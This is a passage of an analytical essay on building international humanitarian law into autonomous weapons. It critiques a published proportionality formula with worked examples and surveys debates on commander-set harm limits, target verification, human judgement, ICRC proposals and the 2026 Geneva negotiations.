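The inequality in the 2023 paper's proportionality formula is reversed. An option passes if its advantage is no greater than *p* times its civilian score. If that product is 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes, but one that does the same harm with an advantage of 8 fails. Under the proportionality rule, a greater advantage can justify more harm, so raising the advantage should never make a lawful attack unlawful.

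Reading the civilian score as a measure of harm does not help, because the formula would then let an attack pass more easily the more civilians it harmed.

The formula is probably a slip in the article itself rather than a web conversion error, because the publisher's typeset version contains it in the same form. The article's text correctly describes *p* as the ratio that separates excessive from non-excessive harm, and the 2022 version applies that rule as intended by requiring harm divided by advantage to be at most *p*. The article also refers to equations numbered up to 10 but contains only seven, which suggests that the mathematics was revised late. If the civilian score is exactly 1 divided by the harm, the correct condition is that advantage times civilian score must be at least 1/*p*. An engineer who coded the printed formula would produce a weapon that blocked important attacks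 and permitted trivial ones with the same expected harm.

The ranking has a smaller inconsistency. The text ranks options by *expected* military advantage, but formula 7 and the description of the ranking module use the unweighted score. An option with several possible results has several unweighted scores. If a programmer used the highest one, an attack with a 10% chance of an advantage of 20 would rank above an attack certain to achieve 8, although the first attack's expected advantage is only 2. The example below uses expected values.

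### A worked example with five options

Suppose a weapon has five options, all against lawful targets. Option A uses a banned munition. The figures are in abstract units, *p* is 0.5, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 4. The example applies the 2022 proportionality formula and the 2023 minimisation test, which tied options pass. No two options have the same advantage, so all five pass the 2023 version of the Article 57(3) test.

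| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage | Proportionality | Goal | Treaty | Minimisation over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| E | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Zurek and colleagues write that the tests can run in parallel, and in their design each test uses the original scores, not another test's output. Minimisation then selects only E, which has the lowest ratio, but E fails the goals test because its advantage is too small. As a result, nothing passes every test, even though B and C fail only minimisation.

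Removing E from the list would not help. A would then have the lowest ratio and be the only option to pass minimisation, but it would fail the treaty test. A prohibited attack would therefore have eliminated two permitted ones. The law does not require this result, because an attacker has to take feasible precautions, and attacking with a banned munition is not a precaution anyone may take.

The Article 57(3) test has the same weakness. Suppose the list also included an option that used a banned munition and had an advantage of 8 and a harm of 0.5. It would eliminate B, which has the same advantage but more harm, and then fail the treaty test.

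The remedy is to run the two comparative tests, minimisation and Article 57(3), only on options that have passed the other three tests. Those three can be run in any order.

In the example, this order removes A, D and E first and leaves B and C. Both pass minimisation because their ratios tie at 0.25. The ranking then puts B first because its advantage is 8 and C's is 4, although B also does twice as much harm. Under the 2022 version, neither would pass, because that test selects an option only if its ratio is strictly lower than every other option's.

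However, running minimisation last makes the outcome depend heavily on the commander's threshold. With a threshold of 2, E would pass and be chosen, although it offers a quarter of B's advantage. With a threshold of 5, C would drop out and B would be the only option left. Above 8, no option would be permitted, since A is banned and D is disproportionate. A commander could therefore remove a less harmful option by asking for more advantage, before the minimisation test could compare it with the others.

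### Why the ranking rarely matters

B and C tie only because the example uses round numbers. In a real system, the scores would come from estimated probabilities and trained functions, so two ratios would almost never be exactly equal. Minimisation would then leave only one option, so there would be nothing to rank. In practice, the model would choose the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage rather than the lawful option with the greatest advantage.

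A small error in an estimate could therefore change which attack is chosen. If B's expected harm were 2.01 instead of 2, its ratio would rise to just over 0.251 and only C would pass, whereas at 1.99 only B would pass. These two harm estimates differ by 1%, but one attack has twice the advantage and about twice the harm of the other.

When a tie does occur, the ranking favours the more harmful option. If two options have the same ratio *k* of civilian harm to military advantage, the harm of each equals *k* times its advantage, so the option with more advantage also does more harm. The exception is a tie at zero, where none of the tied options would harm civilians and the ranking picks the one with the greatest advantage. The ranking works as intended only in this case.

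Ties would be more common if the scores were coarse, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5, or if a designer treated nearly equal ratios as equal. With either change, the ranking would decide more cases, and the weapon would choose the more harmful attack more often. If a designer removed the minimisation test, the ranking would choose among all the proportionate options. An option with an advantage of 9 and a harm of 4 would then beat B, doubling the harm for one extra unit of advantage.

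Minimisation also makes two other tests largely redundant. If two options have equal advantage, the more harmful one has the higher ratio, so minimisation rejects everything that the 2023 version of the Article 57(3) test rejects. The proportionality test then only has to check whether the lowest ratio is at most *p*. If it isn't, every option in the pool was disproportionate. The value of *p* therefore determines only whether the weapon attacks, not which attack it selects. In the example, any *p* from 0.25 upwards gives the same result when minimisation runs last.

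The 2022 version of the Article 57(3) test does make a difference, because it applies to similar advantages as well as equal ones. However, it can conflict with minimisation. Suppose one option has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and another has an advantage of 9.5 and a harm of 1.95. If 9.5 counts as similar to 10, Article 57(3) favours the second option because it does less harm. Minimisation favours the first, because its ratio of harm to advantage is 0.2, compared with about 0.205 for the second. If the two tests run in parallel, both options are therefore rejected.

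The treaty avoids this conflict because its duty to minimise harm covers how to attack, while Article 57(3) covers which target to attack. The model's minimisation test compares all options, including those against different targets. It can therefore make the weapon give up an important target for a minor one with a slightly better ratio, which neither rule requires. Between two ways of attacking the same target, it can also select the more harmful one if that one offers enough extra advantage. The law allows this only if the loss of advantage makes the less harmful attack unfeasible, which a ratio cannot show.

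### What the averages and the cut-off can hide

The 2023 version also mishandles uncertain harm, because it averages civilian scores rather than harm. If the civilian score is 1 divided by the harm, as the ratio in the minimisation test requires, the average gives too much weight to mild results. For example, an attack that is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or 9 has an expected harm of 5. Its civilian scores are 1 and about 0.11, which average about 0.56, the same score as an attack certain to cause a harm of 1.8. If the attack has an advantage of 8, its ratio of expected harm to advantage is 0.625, which fails the proportionality test. Using the averaged civilian score instead gives a ratio of 0.225, so the attack passes, and it also beats B in the minimisation test.

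The score is also undefined when a result harms nobody, because it requires dividing 1 by zero. A designer could cap the score or define it as a fixed maximum minus the harm. The second option would also fix the averaging problem, but multiplying advantage by the new score would no longer give the ratio that the minimisation test is supposed to use. The simplest fix is to average the harm itself and return to the 2022 formulas for proportionality and minimisation, while keeping the 2023 rule that tied options pass.

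The cut-off *t* can exclude rare disasters from the calculation. Suppose B also carried a 1% chance of a harm of 300, perhaps because a store of dangerous material might catch fire. That chance adds 3 to B's expected harm, raising it from 2 to 5 and making B disproportionate. But with *t* at 2%, the model leaves out the fire and B passes.

The effect of the cut-off also depends on how finely the software divides up the possible outcomes. If it treats a 10% risk to a crowd as a single outcome, the risk counts. If it splits the same risk into twenty slightly different outcomes with a probability of 0.5% each, a 2% cut-off removes them all. To avoid this, a designer would have to group similar outcomes before applying the cut-off, or apply no cut-off to serious harm.

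How to treat uncertainty was still under discussion after the 2023 paper. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices*, a 2024 position paper, considers how to account for the uncertainty inherent in every attack when comparing harm and advantage.

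## The view that commanders should set the limits in advance

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers have their weapon compare harm with advantage during the mission. Other writers think commanders should make that comparison in advance. In their view, IHL binds the people who plan and decide on an attack, and an autonomous weapon is a tool they use. The commander would decide where, when and against what the weapon may act, and how much incidental harm each kind of target can justify. The weapon would then only check whether those conditions hold.

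In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher of the US Naval War College made an early legal case for this approach, in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. They concede that software will not soon assess military advantage well, but think this does little to weaken their case, because people make the proportionality decision anyway when they program the weapon, launch it into a particular place or revise its instructions remotely. Those people remain fully responsible. An operator who sends an imprecise weapon into a city, where excessive harm is likely, breaks the proportionality rule even if the software follows its settings exactly.

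Commanders also already make some decisions in advance. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, points out that armed forces could not otherwise use artillery or torpedoes, which reach their targets some time after launch. So the dispute is about how long before a strike a commander may decide, and how much about the target the commander may leave open. Supporters of autonomous weapons want to allow earlier decisions for practical reasons. Schmitt and Thurnher expect enemies to jam the links between weapons and operators, and some fighting to become too fast for people to follow.

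### Three tasks inside a proportionality judgement

Zając writes about ethics, but he works from the legal wording of the proportionality rule. Following the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, he divides the judgement into three tasks: estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive.

Estimating harm means predicting what a particular weapon will do to the people and buildings around a particular target. Zając calls this "physics, not ethics", and notes that armed forces already use software for it. Indirect effects are harder to predict. If a strike on a bridge also cuts a city's electricity, some people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając counts those deaths as part of the harm, and proposes that staff load the locations of essential infrastructure into the weapon's memory, along with restrictions on attacking anything nearby.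 That should work for power stations, but less well for a clinic that opened last week, because its location may not have been loaded yet.

The military advantage of destroying a target depends on the wider plan. Destroying one tank may matter little unless the tank blocks a road that a major offensive is about to use, and often only senior staff know that. Lower-ranking soldiers act on simpler reasons, such as the fear that the tank will kill them, or they trust the assessment that came with their orders. Zając infers that a machine could also rely on an assessment from higher command.

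Deciding what is excessive is the hardest task because harm and advantage share no common scale. Zając asks whether an army may kill three enemy soldiers if two civilians will die as well. He thinks this might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting but not in most other settings. People agree about extreme cases but disagree about many of the cases in between. One proposal sorts both harm and advantage into marginal, moderate and substantial, but he does not think finer categories help, because commanders would then argue about what "moderate" means. He concludes that software cannot do this task without human-level understanding.

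His argument needs two further claims. The first is that different people, or a person and a program, can divide the tasks. His evidence is that lawyers and ethicists routinely judge hypothetical attacks without being able to estimate blast damage themselves. The second is that, hours or even days before a strike, people can sometimes assess the advantage and judge how much harm would be excessive. If both claims hold, the weapon only has to estimate harm and compare it with a limit.

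The separation is not entirely clean, because an estimate of "two deaths" could mean two near-certain deaths or a 4% chance of fifty deaths. A commander might accept one and refuse the other, so whoever sets the limit has to say which kind of estimate it applies to.

### Empty areas, chosen targets and price tags

Zając offers three ways to keep an autonomous weapon within the rule. The most cautious is to use it only where there are no civilians, or to have it abandon any attack that would cause more than negligible harm to them. He thinks this would still allow nearly all air combat, most naval combat and some fighting on land, such as in deserts or fortified zones. A machine can also take precautions that commanders could hardly ask of soldiers, such as letting the enemy shoot first.

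Alternatively, the commander can decide beforehand how much harm a strike on a specific target would justify, and the weapon calls off the strike if it estimates that the harm would be greater. Pilots already fly missions under this kind of limit. Zając adds that a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate, whereas software has no such motive, though it may err in other ways.

Zając's most disputed proposal extends this to whole classes of target. Every few days, commanders would set the number of civilian deaths that destroying a certain type of target, such as a tank, could justify in one sector. He calls this figure a "price tag", a term Amoroso uses critically. Schmitt and Thurnher had described the same method ten years earlier. They thought one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war, and that any such figure must be either very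 conservative or adjustable. A commander who thinks a tank no longer justifies any deaths would not use a weapon with a fixed figure. They also expected later systems to adjust the figure themselves, raising it for a concentration of tanks or changing it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front.

The difference from the Zurek model is easy to write down. Its proportionality test amounts to

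harm ≤ *p* × advantage.

A harm limit set in advance, *L*, replaces the whole right-hand side, so the test becomes harm ≤ *L*. The weapon needs neither an advantage score nor a value for *p*, because people already combined the two when they set *L*. They may have done so without numbers, which matters if, as some critics hold, no number can represent advantage.

Zając argues that price tags would err on the side of restraint. The tag covers only the minimum value of destroying a tank, which is that the enemy has one tank fewer. Any extra value from destroying it in a particular battle counts as zero, because the weapon cannot perceive that value. He admits two exceptions. Destroying a tank gains little if its crew is about to surrender or has already abandoned it, and a weapon may not recognise either situation. Commanders would have to allow for that when deciding whether to use the weapon.

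Several legal scholars reject the idea. Amoroso thinks it trivialises the proportionality rule by making it a matter of counting. Markus Wagner writes that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation, and Louise Doswald-Beck writes that nobody can say a factory is worth *x* civilians. Zając agrees with them about exact figures and about figures set without reference to a particular war. But he argues that reasonable people would agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. If even rough judgements like these were impossible, he says, nobody could apply the rule at all.

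The reply works for very low tags. It may support a tag of one for a tank, but it gives no guidance on whether ten would be acceptable, and the word "usually" means the commander must still recognise unusual cases. Zając also says his methods would satisfy Adil Haque's stricter standard, which would forbid any attack that is not clearly proportionate. This claim is also plausible only if the tags stay low.

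Price tags have two further problems. First, a tag sets only the maximum harm allowed, and attackers must also minimise harm below that limit. A weapon that fires as soon as its estimate falls under the tag would repeat the fault in Arkin's prototype, which stopped searching once it found an acceptable attack. Second, harm adds up across attacks. With a tag of one civilian death per tank, a weapon that destroys twenty tanks may kill twenty civilians, although no one judged whether the whole operation justified twenty deaths. The last few tanks may also be worth less than the first if the enemy's force has already collapsed. Zając cites a suggestion that programmers could make the tag depend on how many targets the weapon has already destroyed. A separate limit on total harm for the mission would be simpler.

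### No-strike lists and the casualty cut-off value

Commanders already restrict human crews with lists and estimates. After checking a possible target, NATO staff may put it on a list of targets open to attack, a restricted list or a no-strike list. Targets on the restricted list are lawful, but special conditions apply to them. The no-strike list names places and objects that forces must not attack, often because doing so could be unlawful. A machine could follow such a list without weighing anything. But the list protects only what staff know about, so a building that isn't on it is not necessarily military.

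The United States has a formal procedure for estimating harm, called collateral damage estimation. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that staff consider the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside. The result determines how senior the officer who approves the strike must be. Because the procedure does not assess military advantage, that officer still has to assess it and weigh the harm against it to decide whether the strike is lawful.

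For some years US forces used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If staff expected a strike to kill more civilians than this number, the decision passed to a higher authority. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had to approve any strike above it. In July 2003 the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

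The cut-off therefore determined only when a strike had to be referred. Whether the strike was lawful still depended on the target's importance, so one expected to kill five civilians could be unlawful and one expected to kill forty could be lawful. US doctrine later dropped the value, probably because people so easily misread it as the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The casualty limits that journalists have reported in Gaza raise the same question of whether such a limit is permission to kill that many civilians. A limit that a commander sets in advance for an autonomous weapon would be such a permission, since the weapon may attack whenever its estimate is at or below the limit. The American procedure is a good precedent for having software estimate harm, but it gives little support for letting a number replace the final decision.

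### What verification leaves until after launch

Setting limits on harm assumes that the weapon has found a lawful target. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines how much of the work of finding one a commander can finish in advance. Sari starts from what armed forces mean by selecting a target, which is a series of choices. They begin with a large pool of candidates and narrow it repeatedly, using political, military, intelligence and legal criteria, until they have approved a few for attack. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the approved target.

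An autonomous weapon would carry out only the last part of this process. People would choose a category, such as a type of enemy vehicle, and describe it in a profile. The weapon would search an area, select the objects that fit the profile and attack them. If people had already chosen the individual vehicle, Sari would not count the weapon as autonomous, because it would have nothing left to select.

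Sari divides the duty to verify targets, in Article 57(2)(a)(i), into four elements:

- gathering information about the target and its surroundings;
- assessing how reliable the information is;
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which all this applies.

A commander can decide before launch that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives, but that decision does not establish whether a particular shape on a road is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty concerns the actual object, so Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet it when activating a weapon that will choose its own targets.

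How much this matters depends on the weapon. Sari discusses the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radar. It recognises its target by the signal that makes the target a hostile radar, so the machine adds little to the commander's decision. Recognising vehicles from images is harder, because the weapon relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. If the weapon could also revise those features by itself, it would start to change the commander's legal decision as well as apply it.

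The commander also has to decide how certain it must be that a target is lawful before the weapon attacks, and states set that standard differently. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Schmitt and Thurnher would set a threshold of doubt before launch, much like a limit on harm, and accept more doubt on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. Because national standards differ, a coalition that shared one weapon might need several settings for it.

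Sari extends the argument to proportionality. He holds that the rule applies only once the weapon has selected a target, because nobody can work out the expected harm or advantage of an attack without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. The weapon then has three options. It can send its data to a person, which slows it down. It can make the judgement itself, which nearly everyone agrees is beyond current AI. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians are at risk, but this makes it much less useful, and harm to civilian property is harder to avoid entirely than harm to people. A limit that commanders set in advance falls between the last two options, since the machine may cause some harm but applies a standard that people chose.

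Sari's argument therefore counts against the simplest version of the second view, in which the commander completes the legal work at launch. But it also removes an obstacle to that view, because he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification tasks to human beings. The article makes planners and decision-makers responsible for getting the work done, without specifying what instruments they may use. He argues that people who insist that no machine may ever make a legal assessment must either conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful or give up the claim. The ICRC insists on the claim but does not call every autonomous weapon unlawful.

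If Sari is right, commanders may set limits in advance, but compliance also depends on how well the machine identifies targets after launch. A commander who does not know how often the machine mistakes lorries for launchers cannot say that the limits are adequate.

### When the advantage changes

Schmitt and Thurnher give an example that shows a problem with this view. Early in a war, an enemy command post may be important enough to justify an attack that would kill five civilians, but it may not be once the enemy's forces are in disarray. Suppose a commander sets a limit of five civilian deaths at dawn, the enemy collapses by noon, and the weapon arrives an hour later and estimates that an attack would kill four. The weapon attacks because four is within the limit. Every component has worked correctly, but the attack has killed four people for very little military advantage.

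Commanders cannot lawfully ignore such changes. Sari notes that the British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly, and that under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, being on an approved list is not sufficient verification of a target.

The weapon may pass up a lawful attack if the target's advantage rises after launch, but if the advantage falls, civilians may die in an attack that is no longer justified. A careful commander would therefore base the limit on the lowest advantage the target might have before the authority to attack expires. In the notation above, *L* should be *p* multiplied by that minimum, not by the advantage at launch. This means a commander can authorise less harm in advance for a longer mission. With *p* at 0.5 and an advantage of 10, the limit at launch would be 5. If the advantage could drop to 4 within six hours, a six-hour mission should have a limit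 of 2. If it could drop to nothing within a day, a day-long mission should have a limit of zero, which is Zając's rule for areas without civilians.

The best reason for short time windows is that, as Zając says, each judgement has an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A railway link that matters to enemy supply will probably still matter tomorrow, but a building may stop being key to a defence within an hour. He would limit an autonomous weapon to roughly the time a pilot gets to carry out a similar order, usually hours and at most about a day.

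Limiting the weapon to a small area also helps, because staff can survey a few streets or a stretch of coast far more thoroughly than a province, leaving fewer unknown objects that the weapon could misidentify. But civilians move, and Schmitt and Thurnher observe that few places are always free of them, so an area limit arguably needs a time limit as well.

Recall is the most direct remedy but the least dependable, because it needs a working radio link, and one reason to use autonomous weapons is that this link is likely to be lost. Zając replies that pilots and submarine crews also lose contact and act on old orders, and that nobody considers this criminal. The comparison holds for facts that neither a crew nor a weapon could know, such as a surrender agreed elsewhere. It is weaker for facts in plain view, because a pilot who sees refugees streaming past the command post, or its staff leaving,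 can understand that the situation has changed even if the orders mention neither, while a weapon reacts only to changes that somebody thought to include. Designers could partly compensate by making the authority to attack lapse unless a commander keeps renewing it, so that a broken link would end the mission.

### American and British policy

US policy is close to the second view. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. The 2012 edition, which Schmitt and Thurnher used, already said that a weapon must finish its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The January 2023 edition, which Sari still cites in 2026, added that engagements must stay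 within the intended geographic area. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment.

The United Kingdom's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can mean setting a system's operating limits beforehand instead of supervising it in real time. The government also said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

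International negotiations progressed in 2026 but did not settle the matter. A UN group of government experts is working from a draft that its chair revises. The June 2026 version calls for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, depending on the weapon and the circumstances, and states that this does not mean constant direct control. Several delegations had objected earlier in the year that the notion was too vague. One clause requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks this could mean that a person must either be responsible for the assessment or carry it out. Only the second meaning would rule out leaving part of the assessment to the machine.

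### What a legal review must establish

Article 36 requires a legal review of a weapon in its intended use, not of a particular attack. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own regulations. Reviewers check the weapon against the general weapon bans and any treaty that covers it. They also review its sensors and software, because these are part of the weapon system.

Schmitt and Thurnher think very few autonomous weapons would fail legal screening outright. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if it could not tell lawful targets from others in any circumstances within its intended use. An anti-personnel weapon meant for cities must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. A weapon without that ability could still pass if its makers intend it for places without civilians, but it must then be possible to confine it to such places and, arguably, to fixed times.

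A review of a weapon that relies on limits set in advance must therefore test whether those limits work. Reviewers need evidence that the weapon stays inside its area, stops on time, does not attack anything on its no-strike list, and estimates harm accurately enough to enforce a ceiling on it. They also need to know how often the weapon misidentifies objects in conditions like those where it will be used. If what the software has learned changes after the review, the evidence may no longer apply.

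An accuracy figure alone can mislead. Suppose a weapon recognises 99% of tanks and wrongly classes 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. In a desert with ten tanks and no other traffic, it would make almost no mistakes. In a district with ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it would class about ten of each as tanks, so about half of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. A harm limit might not prevent this, because the software would count the people inside as tank crew. The review has to state the surroundings in which its findings hold, and a commander who uses the weapon elsewhere can no longer rely on them.

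## The view that people must do the weighing

On the third view, a person must judge the attack itself, in its circumstances, and may not hand that judgement to a machine. A commander who sets a harm limit in advance does weigh harm against advantage, but this view holds that the weighing is too early and too general, because no one yet knows which tank the weapon will find or who will be near it. The ICRC is the best-known holder of this view. The arguments for it come mostly from legal scholars, and someone could accept any one of the four below while rejecting the rest.

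### Judgement in context and the "reasonable commander"

Lawyers commonly test a proportionality decision by asking whether a reasonable commander could have made it with the information available at the time. In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Vestner (2024) calls this standard relatively subjective and notes that it leaves commanders, operators and soldiers a significant margin. Software cannot work with such a margin, so programmers have to turn each legal term into parameters, which converts qualitative judgements into quantities. Vestner calls this effect "objectivisation" and expects it to reach much of targeting law, including military advantage, *hors de combat* status, doubt, excessive harm and the feasibility of precautions.

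Vestner describes this as the law evolving and does not argue against it. Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar who co-authored the 2022 weighting model that Zurek and colleagues drew on, objects. She argues that the law requires a commander's judgement in context, and that a formula replaces that judgement with something else.

A commander considering an attack on a bridge may ask whether the enemy has another crossing, whether the report of a convoy comes from a source that has been wrong before, and whether the refugees seen yesterday are heading for the same road. The answer to one question can change which question she asks next, and even what she counts as an advantage. A scoring function, by contrast, uses only the considerations its designers listed.

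This argument counts against automating the proportionality test and advantage ranking, since both need a figure for military advantage. It also applies to the part of the definition of a military objective that requires "a definite military advantage". It is a much weaker objection to automated checks against a list of banned munitions.

The best reply from those who would build the law into the weapon is that if the law accepts any decision within a range, a formula whose results always fall within that range produces lawful decisions, and more consistent ones than a hundred different officers would. Vestner credits the lawyer Marco Sassòli with an early version of a related point, that using AI may make the law clearer. To reject the reply, a critic has to claim that the law requires human judgment as well as a result that a reasonable commander could have reached. This claim depends on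 whether IHL regulates only effects, a disputed question that the wording of Article 57 does not settle. Researchers can study the width of the range separately by having experts weigh the same attacks.

Those who favour limits set in advance can answer more simply that their commander judges without needing a formula. That answer works for a tank in a desert but less well for the bridge, where the commander's questions depend on what she learns that morning.

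Code also fixes one point in the range for every unit that runs it. A harsh coefficient therefore affects every attack by every weapon that uses it, not only the attacks that one harsh commander orders. If enough armed forces adopted the same figure, lawyers might start to treat it as what a reasonable commander would do, and the standard would change without any state deciding to change it.

### Absolute bans and learned patterns

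Some rules of IHL allow no weighing. For example, nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered, however useful the soldier's death would be. Schieman argues that a learned system may treat such a ban as a strong tendency because it acquires patterns from examples.

Suppose, for example, that a simple scoring system has learned to subtract 50 points when a person appears to be surrendering and to add points for signs of military importance. In almost every case, the subtraction outweighs the additions, and the system holds its fire. But if a surrendering officer's importance adds 60 points, the system recommends an attack. A test set with few such officers would not reveal the problem, because the system would have behaved correctly in every case its developers tried.

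This objection applies to legal screening by a trained model. It affects ranking only indirectly, because if a learned score let a prohibited option into the permitted set, that option could rank first.

Both designs described earlier, Arkin's governor and the reasoning part of the model by Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, address this concern with explicit rules, so that no amount of military advantage can outweigh a prohibition. This works only if the facts that reach the rules are right. The finding that a person has surrendered comes from a recognition system, very likely a learned one. If that system misses one surrender in fifty, the rule module will treat those people as ordinary combatants. It can then permit attacks on them even though it applies its other tests correctly and its ban on attacking people who have surrendered is absolute.

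A defender can fairly point out that soldiers also miss white flags, and that a soldier who does so has made a mistake of fact without treating the ban on attacking people who surrender as negotiable. The question then becomes how often soldiers and weapons make this mistake, and whether a person can notice it in time. Supporters of the commander-limits view have a more practical reply, which is to use weapons only where they will seldom have to recognise a surrender. An example is a weapon that attacks only radar emissions in an area without civilians, although a radar crew can surrender too.

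### The freedom not to attack

Neither of the two objections so far would apply to a machine that made no legal mistakes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that there would still be strong reasons to object to it. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law, but they object that such weapons "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized".

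The argument depends on IHL permitting force against legitimate targets but never requiring it. A person can therefore judge an attack lawful and still decide not to carry it out. A weapon that acts on every legal permission removes this freedom, which Shany and Shereshevsky hold is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in warfare.

The published designs fit the description quite closely. Neither the model by Zurek and colleagues nor Arkin's governor has a step for holding back an attack that has passed the software's tests. In the real incident behind Arkin's cemetery scenario, people chose not to attack, whatever their reasons, but the governor blocked the simulated attack only because researchers had written a rule for that kind of case after the incident.

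The objection applies most strongly to advantage ranking, which is based on the assumption that the most useful lawful attack is the one to make. But it also applies to any delegation of the final decision to kill, including to a weapon that only screens attacks for legality.

A designer might try to meet this objection by programming the weapon to spare one lawful target in twenty. This would save lives, but nobody would have looked at a particular soldier and decided to let him go. The better reply is that a commander can be merciful in advance, by setting limits stricter than the law requires or by leaving the weapon switched off. Zurek and colleagues' goals test allows this, since its thresholds can include a minimum civilian score. Moreover, a gunner who refuses a lawful order may face punishment, so the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky value often belongs to the commander, who keeps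 it until the weapon is activated.

That reply allows for mercy towards categories, such as "no attacks on retreating columns", but not towards an individual whom nobody foresaw. How much this loss matters depends on how one thinks people use their discretion. The 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq that Arkin cites indicates that some use it to be crueller than the law allows. A weapon that prevented both merciful and cruel departures from the rules might leave civilians better off, but it would still be open to the objection from dignity, which does not depend on the number of casualties.

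Shany and Shereshevsky also look for a legal basis for requiring "meaningful human control", the usual phrase for close human involvement in decisions that may take life. They find some support in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. IHL ordinarily takes precedence in combat because it is the more specialised body of law, but they suggest that human rights law might count as more specialised for concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified IHL. This suggestion matters for the Geneva text described below, although states that consider existing IHL sufficient are unlikely to accept it.

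### Judgement weakened by support systems

Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argued in 2025 that decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves, weaken judgement even when a person formally makes the decision.

One way this can happen is through automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, which Vestner lists among the major challenges of using AI in targeting. Shany and Shereshevsky report that critics conclude control may then be human in name only. It can also happen without bias, because an officer who receives a ranked list sees only the options the software generated and kept. If a night attack was never on the list, she may approve the best daytime attack after careful thought and never ask whether to wait until dark. Journalists' accounts of targeting in Gaza have raised similar worries about how much reviewing officers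 actually do.

Advantage ranking is again more open to this objection than screening, because putting one attack at the top already recommends it. Screening can influence the officer more subtly, since labeling an option lawful can lead the officer to treat the legal question as settled, when the label may mean only that an estimate fell below a threshold.

This argument is also a problem for the third view. If officers defer to software, a rule requiring an officer to review each target may produce little more than a signature. Supporters of built-in legal tests can say that a rule open to inspection is better than a tired reviewer, and that people also misread events themselves, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did. Supporters of advance limits can say that a commander planning the day before has time to think that an officer with a queue of targets lacks. Neither reply removes the problem,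 since planners also use support software.

The argument about deference suggests changes to the software. For example, it could show the options unranked, or prompt the officer to write down her own view of the advantage before it displays a score. Experiments comparing officers with and without such changes are needed to find out whether the changes work. The argument alone does not establish that people decide better without the software.

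### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC wants states to turn its view into a treaty. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the targets of all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. Outlook India (2026) reports that on 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president repeated their joint call for international rules.

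These proposals are narrower than a ban on machines ever selecting targets, and they correspond to the arguments above. A ban on targeting people directly would remove most situations in which a weapon must recognise surrender, and most in which a soldier might have shown mercy, though people would still die inside the tanks and ships that the weapons attacked. The restriction to military objectives by nature leaves only targets, such as tanks, whose status lasts long enough for a person to decide it beforehand.

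In practice this brings the ICRC fairly close to the cautious end of the commander-limits view, where Zając would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians. But Zając leaves the choice of limits to commanders, while the ICRC would have a treaty impose some of them on everyone. Proportionality remains hard to judge under either approach, because a tank is a military objective by nature even when it is parked beside a bus, and the person who activates the weapon has to foresee that a bus might be there.

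### The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

States negotiate on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single government can block them. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a binding instrument on meaningful human control under the convention. In 2023, the parties gave a group of governmental experts the more modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session that ran into the next morning.

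The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result a week later. His summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record. The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that IHL applies to them. It requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise both. It also contains measures to reduce risk, provisions on responsibility, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

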